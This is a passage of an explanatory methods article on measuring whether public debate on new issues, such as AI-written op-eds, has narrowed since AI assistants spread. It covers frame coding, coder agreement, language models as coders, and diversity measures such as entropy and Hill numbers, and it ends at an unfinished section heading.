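# Measuring whether public debate on new issues has narrowed since AI assistants spread

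## What it means for a debate to narrow, and why assistants might cause it

A public debate about a moral or political question has a range, which is how many positions people take, how many sides of the question they raise, and how many different reasons they give. Communication researchers treat a wide range as a mark of good news coverage and have built several ways to measure it. These measures gained a new use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people who write about public questions now have access to an AI assistant, a chatbot or writing tool built on a large language model (a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next). Assistants tend to offer everyone the same few arguments, and if enough writers use those arguments, debates could narrow.

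A debate narrows when its range of positions, frames or arguments shrinks, whatever the cause. Narrowing matters most for a new issue, one whose public debate has only just begun and has no settled set of frames, because later writers presumably learn from the early ones what there is to argue about.

### Positions, frames and arguments in one new issue

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* printed an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. Druckenmiller then confirmed that he had used AI to write it, and people began arguing over whether newspapers should print AI-written opinion pieces. The argument was still going in December, when *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a dispute over an essay that a detector had flagged and whose author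 denies using AI.

A position is the side or policy a text supports. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) describes several positions on the use of AI in opinion writing. Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion page, stood by the piece. The *New York Times* forbids contributors to use AI in developing or drafting guest essays. Others take a position between these two, including a university provost whose op-eds a detector had flagged as AI-written. The provost told The Dartmouth that AI made the writing more efficient but did not replace the author's own judgment (*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*, 2026).

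A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text makes central. Druckenmiller compared AI to a calculator, which makes efficiency central. Gigot made authorship central by asking whether a piece carries the contributor's own argument and whether the contributor has the standing to make it. Another writer might focus on readers' trust, or on fairness to second-language writers, whose work AI detectors may wrongly flag.

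Scholars mostly take their formal definition of a frame from Robert Entman, who held that a text frames an issue by selecting some aspects of reality and emphasizing them to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. A text need not contain all four. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a frame about the pandemic, in which the problem is a coming second wave, the cause is government policy, the moral judgment is that the response came too late, and the remedy is for the state to fix in advance which measures apply at each level of spread.

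An argument is a claim together with the reason given for it, such as "It is acceptable for newspapers to print AI-written op-eds, because what matters is whether the idea is the contributor's own." An opponent can use the same frame to argue that newspapers should refuse these op-eds, because nobody can tell whose idea it was.

These three things can change separately. Suppose 100 op-eds appear in the first month of a debate, 50 on each side, and together they use twenty arguments. A year later another 100 appear, again 50 on each side, but all of them discuss the same two arguments, which one side makes and the other rebuts. A count of positions would show no change. People can also agree on a position for different reasons. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that the journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 US newspapers,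 and no editor who replied would accept AI-written op-eds. Those editors shared a position but may have had many different reasons for it.

Style can also change independently of substance, and the two are easy to confuse. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit after ChatGPT's release, found that political discussion had moved further apart in ideology but become milder in tone. Someone looking only at tone might have concluded that people were starting to agree. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, treat language, perspective and reasoning as separate kinds of diversity, but the declines they cite in real-world writing, on Reddit and in science, are in stylistic variety, which is weak evidence about arguments. Mulder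 and colleagues point out that different wording can express the same perspective. Similarly, two opponents can write in the same style.

### Texts, repertoires and opinions

"The debate has narrowed" may refer to the texts in circulation, to the arguments people can produce unaided, or to the opinions they hold. For example, a teacher who can think of five reasons why newspapers should refuse AI-written op-eds might ask an assistant for a draft, get the two usual reasons, and submit it. If many people do the same, the published texts narrow, but people can still produce as many arguments unaided as before. An experimenter could check this by asking them for reasons without an assistant. After some years of reading such texts, people might know only the two usual reasons, and then the arguments they can produce unaided would have narrowed too. Opinions could remain evenly split throughout,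 since people can hold opposite views just as firmly when they know few arguments for them.

The usual measures of range use published text, so they mostly describe the texts in circulation. Researchers need experiments to learn what people can produce unaided and surveys to learn what they believe, so a narrower range of texts doesn't by itself show that people's thinking has narrowed.

### Whether a wide range is worth having

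The communication scholar Mauro Porto made a well-known argument for diverse frames. In his model of the "interpreting citizen", people use frames to judge an issue and the political positions on it. A citizen who sees only one frame can judge the issue only in that frame's terms, so news coverage should offer several. Weiß, Kösters and Mahrt (2020) take up this model in *Democratic Theory and the Potential of Value Frames in Assessing Media Performance*.

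However, some standardisation helps people coordinate. Camps that argue from the same few considerations can answer each other, and a parliament cannot vote on forty proposals at once. Sourati and colleagues, who mostly worry about homogenisation, acknowledge that assistants can make communication more efficient, particularly in formal or high-stakes settings. Some arguments should also disappear, because they rest on factual mistakes that have since been corrected.

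The harm from losing a frame therefore depends on which frame is lost. In *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, Baden and Springer distinguish equivalent, complementary and competing frames. Porto's reason applies in full when a debate loses a competing frame, because readers lose a way of disagreeing, whereas losing one of two equivalent frames removes only a phrasing. A measure that counts both losses equally will overstate the harm in some debates and understate it in others.

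### Two routes from assistants to a narrower debate

Assistants could narrow a debate by writing some of its texts. If they favour a few arguments, every op-ed, press release or comment they draft makes those arguments more common. The share of texts they write limits this effect. If assistants wrote 5% of the texts in a debate and gave the same argument every time, the other 95% would be as varied as before.

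The other route is through the people who use assistants. Someone asks an assistant about an issue, reads the arguments it lists, and later repeats them in their own words, in writing or conversation. Sourati and colleagues stress that the same suggestions reach millions of users, who absorb them and pass them on, so even people who never use an assistant meet its arguments second-hand. The share of text that assistants write limits the first route but not this one, because it doesn't limit the share of arguments they suggest.

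*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined several collections of conversations with assistants and found that people regularly discuss politics with them, though in a minority of conversations. In every collection, the political conversations were longer than the rest and closer to working through a problem than to looking up a fact. The collections are not samples of all users, so they can't be used to estimate how many people pick up arguments from assistants.

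The routes can also reinforce each other. Assistants now search the web before they answer, and some of the text they find was written by other assistants. Using a classifier, *RAG Collapse* (2026) estimates that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, rising to 42.7% in June.

Neither route necessarily narrows debate. A person who had one reason in mind and gets four from an assistant now has more to draw on, though if everyone gets the same four, the debate as a whole may still narrow. Assistants also make writing easier for people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and those people may bring positions that the usual contributors lack.

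### How much public text assistants write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count of AI-written text. It covers 5.1 million webpages sampled from 71 snapshots of the web between 2019 and August 2026, and corrects for the known errors of the detection software it used. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025 and 45,000 older and newer opinion pieces for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Albergotti used Pangram on a month of guest pieces in August 2026.

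| Texts | Period | Share containing AI-written text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All webpages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages only in English | August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages with no English | August 2026 | 17.0% | Visokay and colleagues |
| .com pages | August 2026 | 29.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| .edu and .gov pages | August 2026 | 6.1% and 5.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
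| Pages on the least central sites | August 2026 | 27.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the most central sites | August 2026 | 11.6% | Visokay and colleagues |
| US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 2022 | 0.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | January to September 2025 | 3.4% | Russell and colleagues |
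| Guest opinion pieces in the same three papers | Late July to late August 2026 | 16% | Albergotti |

In this count, a site is central when many other well-linked sites link to it. The web figures include any page that a model generated or revised. They have risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

The 24% figure may be too high or too low for debates. It could be too high because much of the growth comes from small businesses and personal sites that host no debate, such as the dog-walking service and rabbit breeder mentioned by Visokay and colleagues. It could be too low because the web is full of old pages, while a debate on a new issue consists entirely of recent ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July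 2026, but in 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. The 35% figure covers only pages with a detectable date, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

That 10% is far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues give for English pages a month later. Both teams used the same open detector, but Bestvater and colleagues report the raw share it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for errors. The teams also counted different pages, which probably explains some of the gap. The level is therefore much less certain than the upward trend.

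Opinion pages are closer to public debate. In summer 2025, 4.6% of opinion pieces in the three national papers contained AI text, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the opinion pieces with AI text were by guest writers; Russell and colleagues found almost none by veteran columnists. Albergotti's 16% figure from 2026 covers only guest writers, so it doesn't show a fourfold rise in a year. Of the 310 pieces Albergotti counted, 10 were at least 80% AI-written and another 40 were partly AI-written. False positives can't explain much of this, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces that the papers had published before December 2022.

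Politicians use assistants too, though the evidence shows more clearly that their use is growing than how much they use them. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, posts and emails from campaigns among 12,977 US candidates. It found that detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, more among challengers than incumbents. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady increase from 2022 in British ministers' written statements and in motions by Swedish members of parliament. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tracked the em dash, which assistants favour, in 146,239 congressional press releases and found that its frequency stayed flat through 2024 and rose in 2025, though a change in fashion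 could also explain the rise.

All these figures describe who worded a text, not who thought of the argument. Most of the AI use that Russell and colleagues found in opinion pieces was in texts that mixed human and machine passages, and a contributor may have brought a finished argument to the assistant and asked only for better sentences. Another may have taken the whole argument from an assistant and written it up in their own words, which no detector will flag.

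### No earlier self to compare with

Suppose a researcher counts twenty arguments about AI-written op-eds in September 2026 and eight in September 2027. The researcher can't compare this drop with how the same debate went before assistants, because in 2016 nobody was arguing about whether a newspaper may print an op-ed by ChatGPT. The same is true of every issue that arose after 2022, including issues unrelated to AI.

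The researcher also can't attribute the loss of twelve arguments to assistants, because debates narrow with age anyway. Ordinary consolidation, the narrowing that would happen with age if there were no assistants, could account for all, some or none of the twelve. Older issues such as the death penalty were debated before assistants existed, but their frames settled long ago, and the effect of assistants on a settled debate may be a poor guide to their effect on one that is still forming. The remaining option is to compare the debate with those on other issues that were new before 2022. The researcher then has to defend the assumption that, without assistants, a debate over op-eds in 2026 would have aged like a debate over e-cigarettes in 2013.

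## Sorting texts into positions and frames

A researcher comparing the debate over AI-written op-eds with the 2013 debate over e-cigarettes has to turn both into counts. Content analysts do this by coding, which means reading each text and assigning it to categories from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. The researcher chooses the texts and the unit to code, writes the codebook, trains coders until they agree, has them code the rest, and corrects for their errors. A mistake at any of these steps can make a debate look narrower than it is, or hide a real narrowing.

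### Choosing the texts and the unit

Most studies start with a keyword search and then discard irrelevant texts. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, did this for the 2022 US mpox outbreak, which was then a new issue. They searched six months of online news for "mpox" or "monkeypox" and removed near-identical copies, which left 3,314 articles from 131 outlets. They then discarded the roughly one third that weren't mainly about the outbreak, reducing the set to 2,224. This filtering was easy to automate, since even a simple classifier that ignores word order agreed almost perfectly with the human coders.

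Removing copies is riskier in a study of narrowing because it can discard evidence of the narrowing itself. If fifty people each submit nearly the same assistant-written letter, a filter for near-identical texts keeps only one. It is safer to remove only reprints of the same piece by the same author, and to apply that rule to every period.

Coders can classify whole articles, paragraphs or single claims. In an article, they can record every frame or only the primary one, which *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) defines as the frame that comes across most strongly. With one primary frame per article, the shares of all frames add up to 100%, which makes it easy to measure how evenly articles are spread across frames. But if op-eds keep their main frame and drop all others, the primary frames won't change. Recording every frame would show this loss, though longer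 articles contain more frames and coders differ in how many they notice. In *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), individual coders averaged between 2.0 and 3.7 frames per article.

Coding paragraphs gives more detail than coding whole articles. The experts whom Mulder and colleagues consulted found that each part of a frame, such as the cause or the remedy, usually sits within one paragraph. But in *Clash of the models* (2026), 68.3% of about 3,000 hand-coded news paragraphs fitted none of five general frames, and only 32 paragraphs fitted the human interest frame. Coders also disagree about where smaller units begin and end. When Card and colleagues had coders highlight the passages that signalled each frame, agreement on the passages averaged between 0.08 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For op-eds, the article is probably the best unit for coding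 positions and frames, but arguments need to be coded claim by claim.

### A general codebook or one built for the issue

In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) set out to study how frames develop and spread across issues, so they needed categories that fit all of them. Their codebook has fourteen named categories, including economics, morality, fairness, legality, security and public opinion, and a fifteenth for everything else. It is 44 pages long, largely because the categories overlap. For example, an article about a lack of money for an anti-smoking programme counts as both economics and "capacity and resources".

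The codebook also codes tone separately as pro, anti or neutral, which allows only three positions. An editor who would print AI-written op-eds with a disclosure and one who would print them without a disclosure might both count as pro. To measure the range of positions, a researcher needs a list of the policies people propose.

A general codebook can be used on large amounts of text. Card and colleagues applied one to about 20,000 newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage to create the Media Frames Corpus. Kwak, An and Ahn (2020), in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*, trained a classifier on this corpus and coded nearly everything the newspaper published from 2000 to 2017. Their results show that the categories are coarse, since the classifier put 58% of articles tagged "baseball" under cultural identity.

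Broad frames can hide a disagreement completely. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (Roy and Goldwasser, 2020) compared left- and right-leaning US coverage of abortion, immigration and gun control. On immigration, a left-leaning article described undocumented workers who earn less than the minimum wage, and a right-leaning one blamed immigration for Americans' stagnant wages. Both use the economic frame, so Roy and Goldwasser divided the broad frames into subframes such as "minimum wage" and "salary stagnation". They also ranked the words typical of each broad frame by their prominence on each side. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.94, which made the two sides look almost identical. For the longer phrases that mark subframes, the correlation was only 0.25 to 0.40.

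Roy and Goldwasser measured the correlation using indicator words and phrases rather than hand-coded articles, and longer phrases are rarer, which probably lowers the correlation somewhat. But the phrases also predicted an article's political leaning better than single words, so at least part of the difference is real. This matters for a study of narrowing because a debate can lose most of its subframes without any change in its broad frames. Roy and Goldwasser list five economic subframes for immigration. If four of them disappeared and the fifth took over their share, a researcher using a general codebook would record the same amount of economic framing as before.

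Researchers of the death penalty have shown, using a long list of arguments, that a codebook built for one issue can detect such losses. But the researcher decides how many categories the codebook has. Kunjar and colleagues read 100 mpox articles and chose seven frames, including sexual stigma, public health failure and global relations. A language model given a sample of the same size proposed eleven, which matched five of the seven. Both numbers are valid, so if a codebook for mpox had seven frames and one for e-cigarettes had eleven, that would not show that the e-cigarette debate was wider.

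Nesting the two kinds of codebook avoids much of this problem. Each of Roy and Goldwasser's subframes belongs to one of the general frames, so a researcher could use the general frames to compare issues and the subframes to follow each issue over time.

### Codebooks for a new issue

A general codebook may fit a new issue badly without anyone noticing. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) had two coders apply the fifteen categories to 300 Brazilian news articles, many on issues the categories weren't designed for. The coders agreed well, but they used six frames fewer than 20 times each and never used cultural identity. When no specific frame fitted, they fell back on general ones such as economics, which Daffara and colleagues list among the reasons for the high agreement. Good agreement therefore doesn't show that a codebook fits.

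The frames in a codebook for a new issue depend on when the researcher writes it. Suppose the debate over AI-written op-eds has ten frames in its first month, and over the next year five disappear and five new ones appear, so it still has ten. A researcher using a codebook written in the first month would count ten frames at the start and five at the end, and wrongly conclude that the debate had narrowed. With a codebook written at the end, the count would rise from five to ten. If the debate had really narrowed, this later codebook would omit some of the frames that had disappeared, and the researcher would underestimate the narrowing.

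The obvious remedy is to write the codebook from equal numbers of texts from every period, because a simple random sample would come mostly from the debate's busiest weeks. The sample must also be large. If a frame appears in 1% of articles, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99^100). Rare frames are presumably the first to disappear when a debate narrows, so a small sample may miss the frames most useful for detecting narrowing.

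Coders also need an open category. When a text fits nothing in the codebook, they mark it "other" and describe its frame in a few words. If the same description keeps turning up, the researcher makes it a category and has all earlier texts recoded. Card and colleagues had less than 10% of articles in "other". If that share grows over time, it suggests that the codebook is going out of date.

Finally, the coders should work through all periods together, in random order and without seeing the dates. Coding changes as coders gain practice and guidelines improve. When Card and colleagues had the same immigration articles coded at two stages of their project, mostly by different coders, agreement was significantly higher at the later stage. If one team codes the e-cigarette debate in spring and the op-ed debate in autumn, some of the difference between the debates will come from the coding. Hiding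 the dates will only partly work, because coders will recognise any text that mentions ChatGPT as recent.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders who pick labels at random will sometimes agree, so the raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 op-eds is mainly about authorship or efficiency.

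| | Coder B: authorship | Coder B: efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: authorship | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Coder A: efficiency | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 op-eds, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would choose authorship 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and efficiency 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, about the level researchers usually accept as reliable. A related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, calculates chance agreement from all coders' pooled labels and also works with more than two coders or with missing labels.

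Kappa matters most for rare frames. Suppose two coders each find a frame in 5 of 100 op-eds, but only 2 op-eds are in both sets. They agree on 94 op-eds, including 92 where neither finds the frame, but kappa is only 0.37.

Coders improve by discussing their disagreements. The two coders of the mpox articles reached a kappa of 0.57 in their first round and 0.84 in their second, after discussing where they had disagreed. Because of that discussion, 0.84 probably overstates how well they would agree on fresh texts. Hand coding is also slow. Daffara and colleagues paid each coder for 27 hours to code 300 short articles, or more than five minutes an article.

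### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of texts in the time a person takes to code a few, and researchers have measured how well it codes them. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tests a more recent model than the two 2025 studies above, on the harder task of detecting time-related frames in English and German news. It uses the F1 score, which is high only when a coder finds most of the frames in the texts and reports few that aren't there.

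| Task | Coder | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mpox frames | Humans, before and after discussion | Kappa 0.57 and 0.84 | Kunjar and colleagues |
| Seven mpox frames | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa 0.63 | Kunjar and colleagues |
| Seven mpox frames | GPT-OSS-20B | Kappa 0.52 | Kunjar and colleagues |
| Seven mpox frames | DeBERTa, a small model trained on hand-coded articles | Kappa 0.45 | Kunjar and colleagues |
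| Fifteen general frames, US news | GPT-4o | Accuracy 0.46 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Fifteen general frames, US news | XLM-RoBERTa, a small model trained on this corpus | Accuracy 0.67 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Fifteen general frames, Brazilian news | GPT-4o | Accuracy 0.59 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Fifteen general frames, Brazilian news | XLM-RoBERTa, trained on US news | Accuracy 0.53 | Daffara and colleagues |
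| Temporal frames | GPT-5.2 | F1 0.31 | *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* |
| Temporal frames | Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the task | F1 0.44 | *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* |

Small trained models do well on material like their training data and worse elsewhere, which is a serious drawback for a new issue. They also do poorly on rare frames. In articles about mpox, DeBERTa was the best model for the two most common frames, but BERT, another small model, did no better than chance on the global relations frame, which appeared in 10% of articles. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well overall as the human coders did before their discussion, though its kappa ranged from 0.95 on racial disparities to 0.42 on epidemic preparedness.

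Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably code better, but even a model with a good average score may not follow the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave small open models codebooks for political texts and then swapped the labels, so that the definition of a riot, for example, appeared under another category's name. A coder who followed the definitions would have done just as well as before, but the models did worse, so they were relying partly on the labels' usual meanings. That is a problem for a frame such as "authorship", which a researcher might define quite narrowly.

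The other reason is that even a model that labels texts fairly accurately can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether tweets that mention Trump more often frame content moderation as a problem. With the best models, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels about 31% of the time. For frame coding, the figure exceeded 65% in some set-ups. Comparing the frames of a debate before and after 2022 also tests for a difference between two groups of texts.

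Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher who tried several models and prompt wordings could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. A study of narrowing should therefore settle on its model and prompt before anyone sees the results.

### How coding errors change the measured range

Errors don't simply cancel out when a researcher measures range. Suppose a debate has five frames and 100 texts in each of two periods. In the first period, the texts are spread evenly across the frames. In the second, 80 texts use one frame and the other four frames have 5 texts each. The effective number of frames, calculated from entropy using a formula in the next section, falls from 5.0 to 2.2.

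| Coder | Early texts in each frame | Effective number | Late texts in each frame | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.0 | 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.2 |
| Gives a random wrong label to 20% of texts | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.0 | 65, 8.75, 8.75, 8.75, 8.75 | 3.1 |
| Puts half the texts of the other four frames into the first | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3.4 | 90, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.6 |

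Random errors raise entropy in the late period because they move more texts out of the common frame than into it, which shrinks the measured narrowing from 56% to 38%. A coder who favours the common label, as Daffara and colleagues' coders favoured general frames, lowers entropy in both periods. In this example, the measured narrowing is then 53%, close to the true 56%, but the measured entropy is far too low in both periods.

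The larger danger is an error rate that differs between the debates. Suppose both debates really look like the late one here, but a coder who makes random errors codes the first and a perfect coder codes the second. The effective number would then fall from 3.1 to 2.2, and researchers would report a narrowing of about 30% that hadn't happened.

A language model could easily make such uneven errors. Its training text probably includes years of articles and commentary about e-cigarettes, perhaps even studies of how the news framed them, but little or nothing about a debate that began in August 2026. Random errors on the newer debate would make it look wider, which may hide a real narrowing. If the model instead uses general labels for texts it can't classify well, the debate will look narrower, and the researcher may wrongly attribute this to assistants.

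Outsiders can't easily tell which issues a model's training data covered. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that training data often ends well before a model's release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs. A single test on newer material doesn't settle the question either, because the result can depend on the type of question. *Test of Time* (2025) asked eight models about research papers from a 26-month period. The models did worse on papers published after their cutoff when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, but not when a language model had written the questions from the same papers. Both types tested factual knowledge, so the results don't show how much less accurately models code frames on new issues. Researchers have to check that against human codes for each debate.

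### Correcting with a hand-coded subsample

Researchers can also use those human codes to correct the model's estimates. Suppose a model codes 10,000 op-eds and assigns 30% to the efficiency frame. Human coders then code a random 500 of them. In these 500, the model assigned 31% to efficiency and the humans 22%, so the model overstated the share by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from the model's 30% for all the op-eds gives a corrected share of 21%.

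The researcher could have used the 500 human codes alone and reported 22%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If the model and the humans disagree on 11% of the op-eds, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.8 points. The gain is modest, but it grows as the model makes fewer errors.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes several methods that build on this idea, along with free software for them. Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimates using the model's errors on the hand-coded texts. Design-based supervised learning also accounts for each text's chance of being selected for hand-coding, so a researcher can deliberately select more texts from, say, the quiet early weeks of a debate. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the precision of the corrected estimates also depends on whether the researcher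 keeps the probability the model gives to each label or only the most likely label.

Researchers studying narrowing should make the correction separately for each issue and period, since the model's errors may differ between them. The shares of rare frames are still hard to estimate, because a frame that appears in 1% of texts will turn up about five times among 500, and a correction based on so few cases can even produce a negative share. Correction also can't recover a frame that is missing from the codebook.

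Human coders make mistakes too, and most of these methods treat their codes as correct. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that allows for these errors, provided they are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. If coders worked through the debates in date order and made more mistakes as they tired, that condition would not hold, which is another reason to mix the periods. The method also cuts standard errors by more than half when the model is moderately accurate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem.

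Correction also makes real differences harder to find. When Baumann and colleagues tested it, false positives fell to the expected rate, but the share of true differences the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Researchers may not need a model for many new issues, because the debate is small enough to read. Even at ten minutes per op-ed, two people could each code 600 op-eds in 100 hours.

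## Computing entropy from coded frames

After coding, the researcher has a count of texts for each frame in each period and needs one number per period to measure the range of frames. Ecologists face the same task when they compare the range of species in two forests, and they developed many of the methods that follow.

### Entropy and the effective number of frames

Shannon entropy depends only on each frame's share of the texts:

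H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a frame's share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all frames. H is 0 when every text uses the same frame. With K frames, its maximum is ln K, which it reaches when all K are equally common. Higher values mean that the frame of a randomly picked text is harder to guess.

Suppose the debate over AI-written op-eds has five frames. In the first month their shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and a year later they are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. For the first month, 0.30 × ln 0.30 is −0.361, and the other four terms are −0.347, −0.322, −0.285 and −0.230, so H is 1.54 nats. The later shares give 1.16 nats. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

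Most people find nats hard to interpret, so it helps to convert H to an effective number of frames, e^H. The early debate has 4.7 effective frames, so it is as varied as a debate with 4.7 equally common frames. The later debate has 3.2 effective frames.

Researchers who report that a debate narrowed by some percentage should calculate that percentage from the effective number, not from H. If a debate goes from ten equally common frames to five, the effective number also falls by half, while H falls only 30%, from 2.30 to 1.61. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, calls this property of effective numbers the replication principle, which says that pooling two equally diverse collections with nothing in common should double the diversity.

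Some researchers divide H by its maximum, ln K, to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. In the example, it falls from 0.96 to 0.72. K should be the number of frames in the codebook, and the same for both periods. Using the number of frames that occur in each period instead would give both the ten-frame debate and the five-frame debate a score of exactly 1, hiding the narrowing.

### Simpson's index and the Hill numbers

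Simpson's index, Σp², is the sum of the squared shares and gives the chance that two texts picked at random use the same frame. Economists call it the Herfindahl index and use it to judge how close a market is to a monopoly. The index rises as a debate narrows, so researchers subtract it from 1 or take its reciprocal, 1/Σp², to get a measure that falls instead. The reciprocal is also an effective number, and political scientists use it to measure the effective number of parties in a country.

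Both effective numbers belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, the Hill number is the number of frames that occur. At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit there is e^H. With q = 2 it is 1/Σp². Raising q shifts weight from rare categories to dominant ones, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a mathematical case for the whole family. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) sets out a short list of requirements that only Hill numbers meet, provided all categories count as completely different from one another.

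| Measure | First month | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames that occur (q = 0) | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Entropy H, in nats | 1.54 | 1.16 | −25% |
| Effective number, Shannon (q = 1) | 4.7 | 3.2 | −32% |
| Effective number, Simpson (q = 2) | 4.4 | 2.4 | −46% |
| Chance that two texts differ in frame (1 − Σp²) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −25% |

The Simpson version falls most here because the main change is that one frame came to dominate. The order reverses when a debate loses its rare frames. Suppose two frames have 50% and 40% of the texts and ten others have 1% each. If the ten disappear and the two end up with 55% and 45%, the number of frames drops from 12 to 2 (83%), the Shannon version from 3.2 to 2.0 (38%), and the Simpson version from 2.4 to 2.0 (19%).

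Assistants could plausibly cause both kinds of change, by making a few frames more common and leaving out rare ones. There is no single correct measure of how much a debate narrowed, so a study should either choose q before anyone sees the results or report the results for all three values of q.

None of these measures depends on which frame has which share. If authorship and efficiency swapped shares, or if five new frames replaced the old five and had the same shares, every number in the table would stay the same.

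### The case for Shannon's H

Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, compared H, 1 − Σp² and normalised versions of both. They wanted a measure that responds about equally to equal shifts in attention, whether attention is already concentrated or still spread widely.

One simulation started with 100 equally common items and removed them one by one until a single item had all the attention. The measure 1 − Σp² is 0.99 with 100 items, 0.98 with 50 and 0.90 with ten, so a debate could lose nine tenths of its frames while the measure fell by only 0.09. Over the same range, H falls from 4.61 to 3.91 to 2.30. A second simulation generated four series of 20 periods each, with random noise alone or with added regular rises, sudden drops or an upward trend. When diversity was already high, 1 − Σp² made rises look much smaller than drops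 of similar size, while H followed the built-in changes more closely.

Boydstun and colleagues intend the measures for frames as well as issues, but their three real datasets covered the spread of attention across issues. The spread of US voluntary associations across issues barely changed from 1971 to 2001, and all four measures were flat. On the front page of the *New York Times* from 1996 to 2006, all four dipped during the 2000 presidential election, the deployment of troops to Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq, but the two Herfindahl measures dipped less. The pattern was similar for British Acts of Parliament from 1911 to 2008. Boydstun and colleagues concluded that researchers should use H, or normalised H when differences in the number of possible items don't matter to the question.

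The simulation with 100 items is a good argument against 1 − Σp², but not against 1/Σp². The remaining items always have equal shares, so every Hill number equals the number of items, and both e^H and 1/Σp² would have fallen from 100 to 50 to 10. 1 − Σp² is insensitive because it subtracts from 1, not because it squares the shares. Larger swings in real data don't prove that a measure is better, since some of the swings may be noise.

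Another reason to make H the default is that, as Van Dam notes, q = 1 weighs rare and common categories equally and is the only Hill number that splits properly into diversity within and between groups.

### Why small samples look narrow

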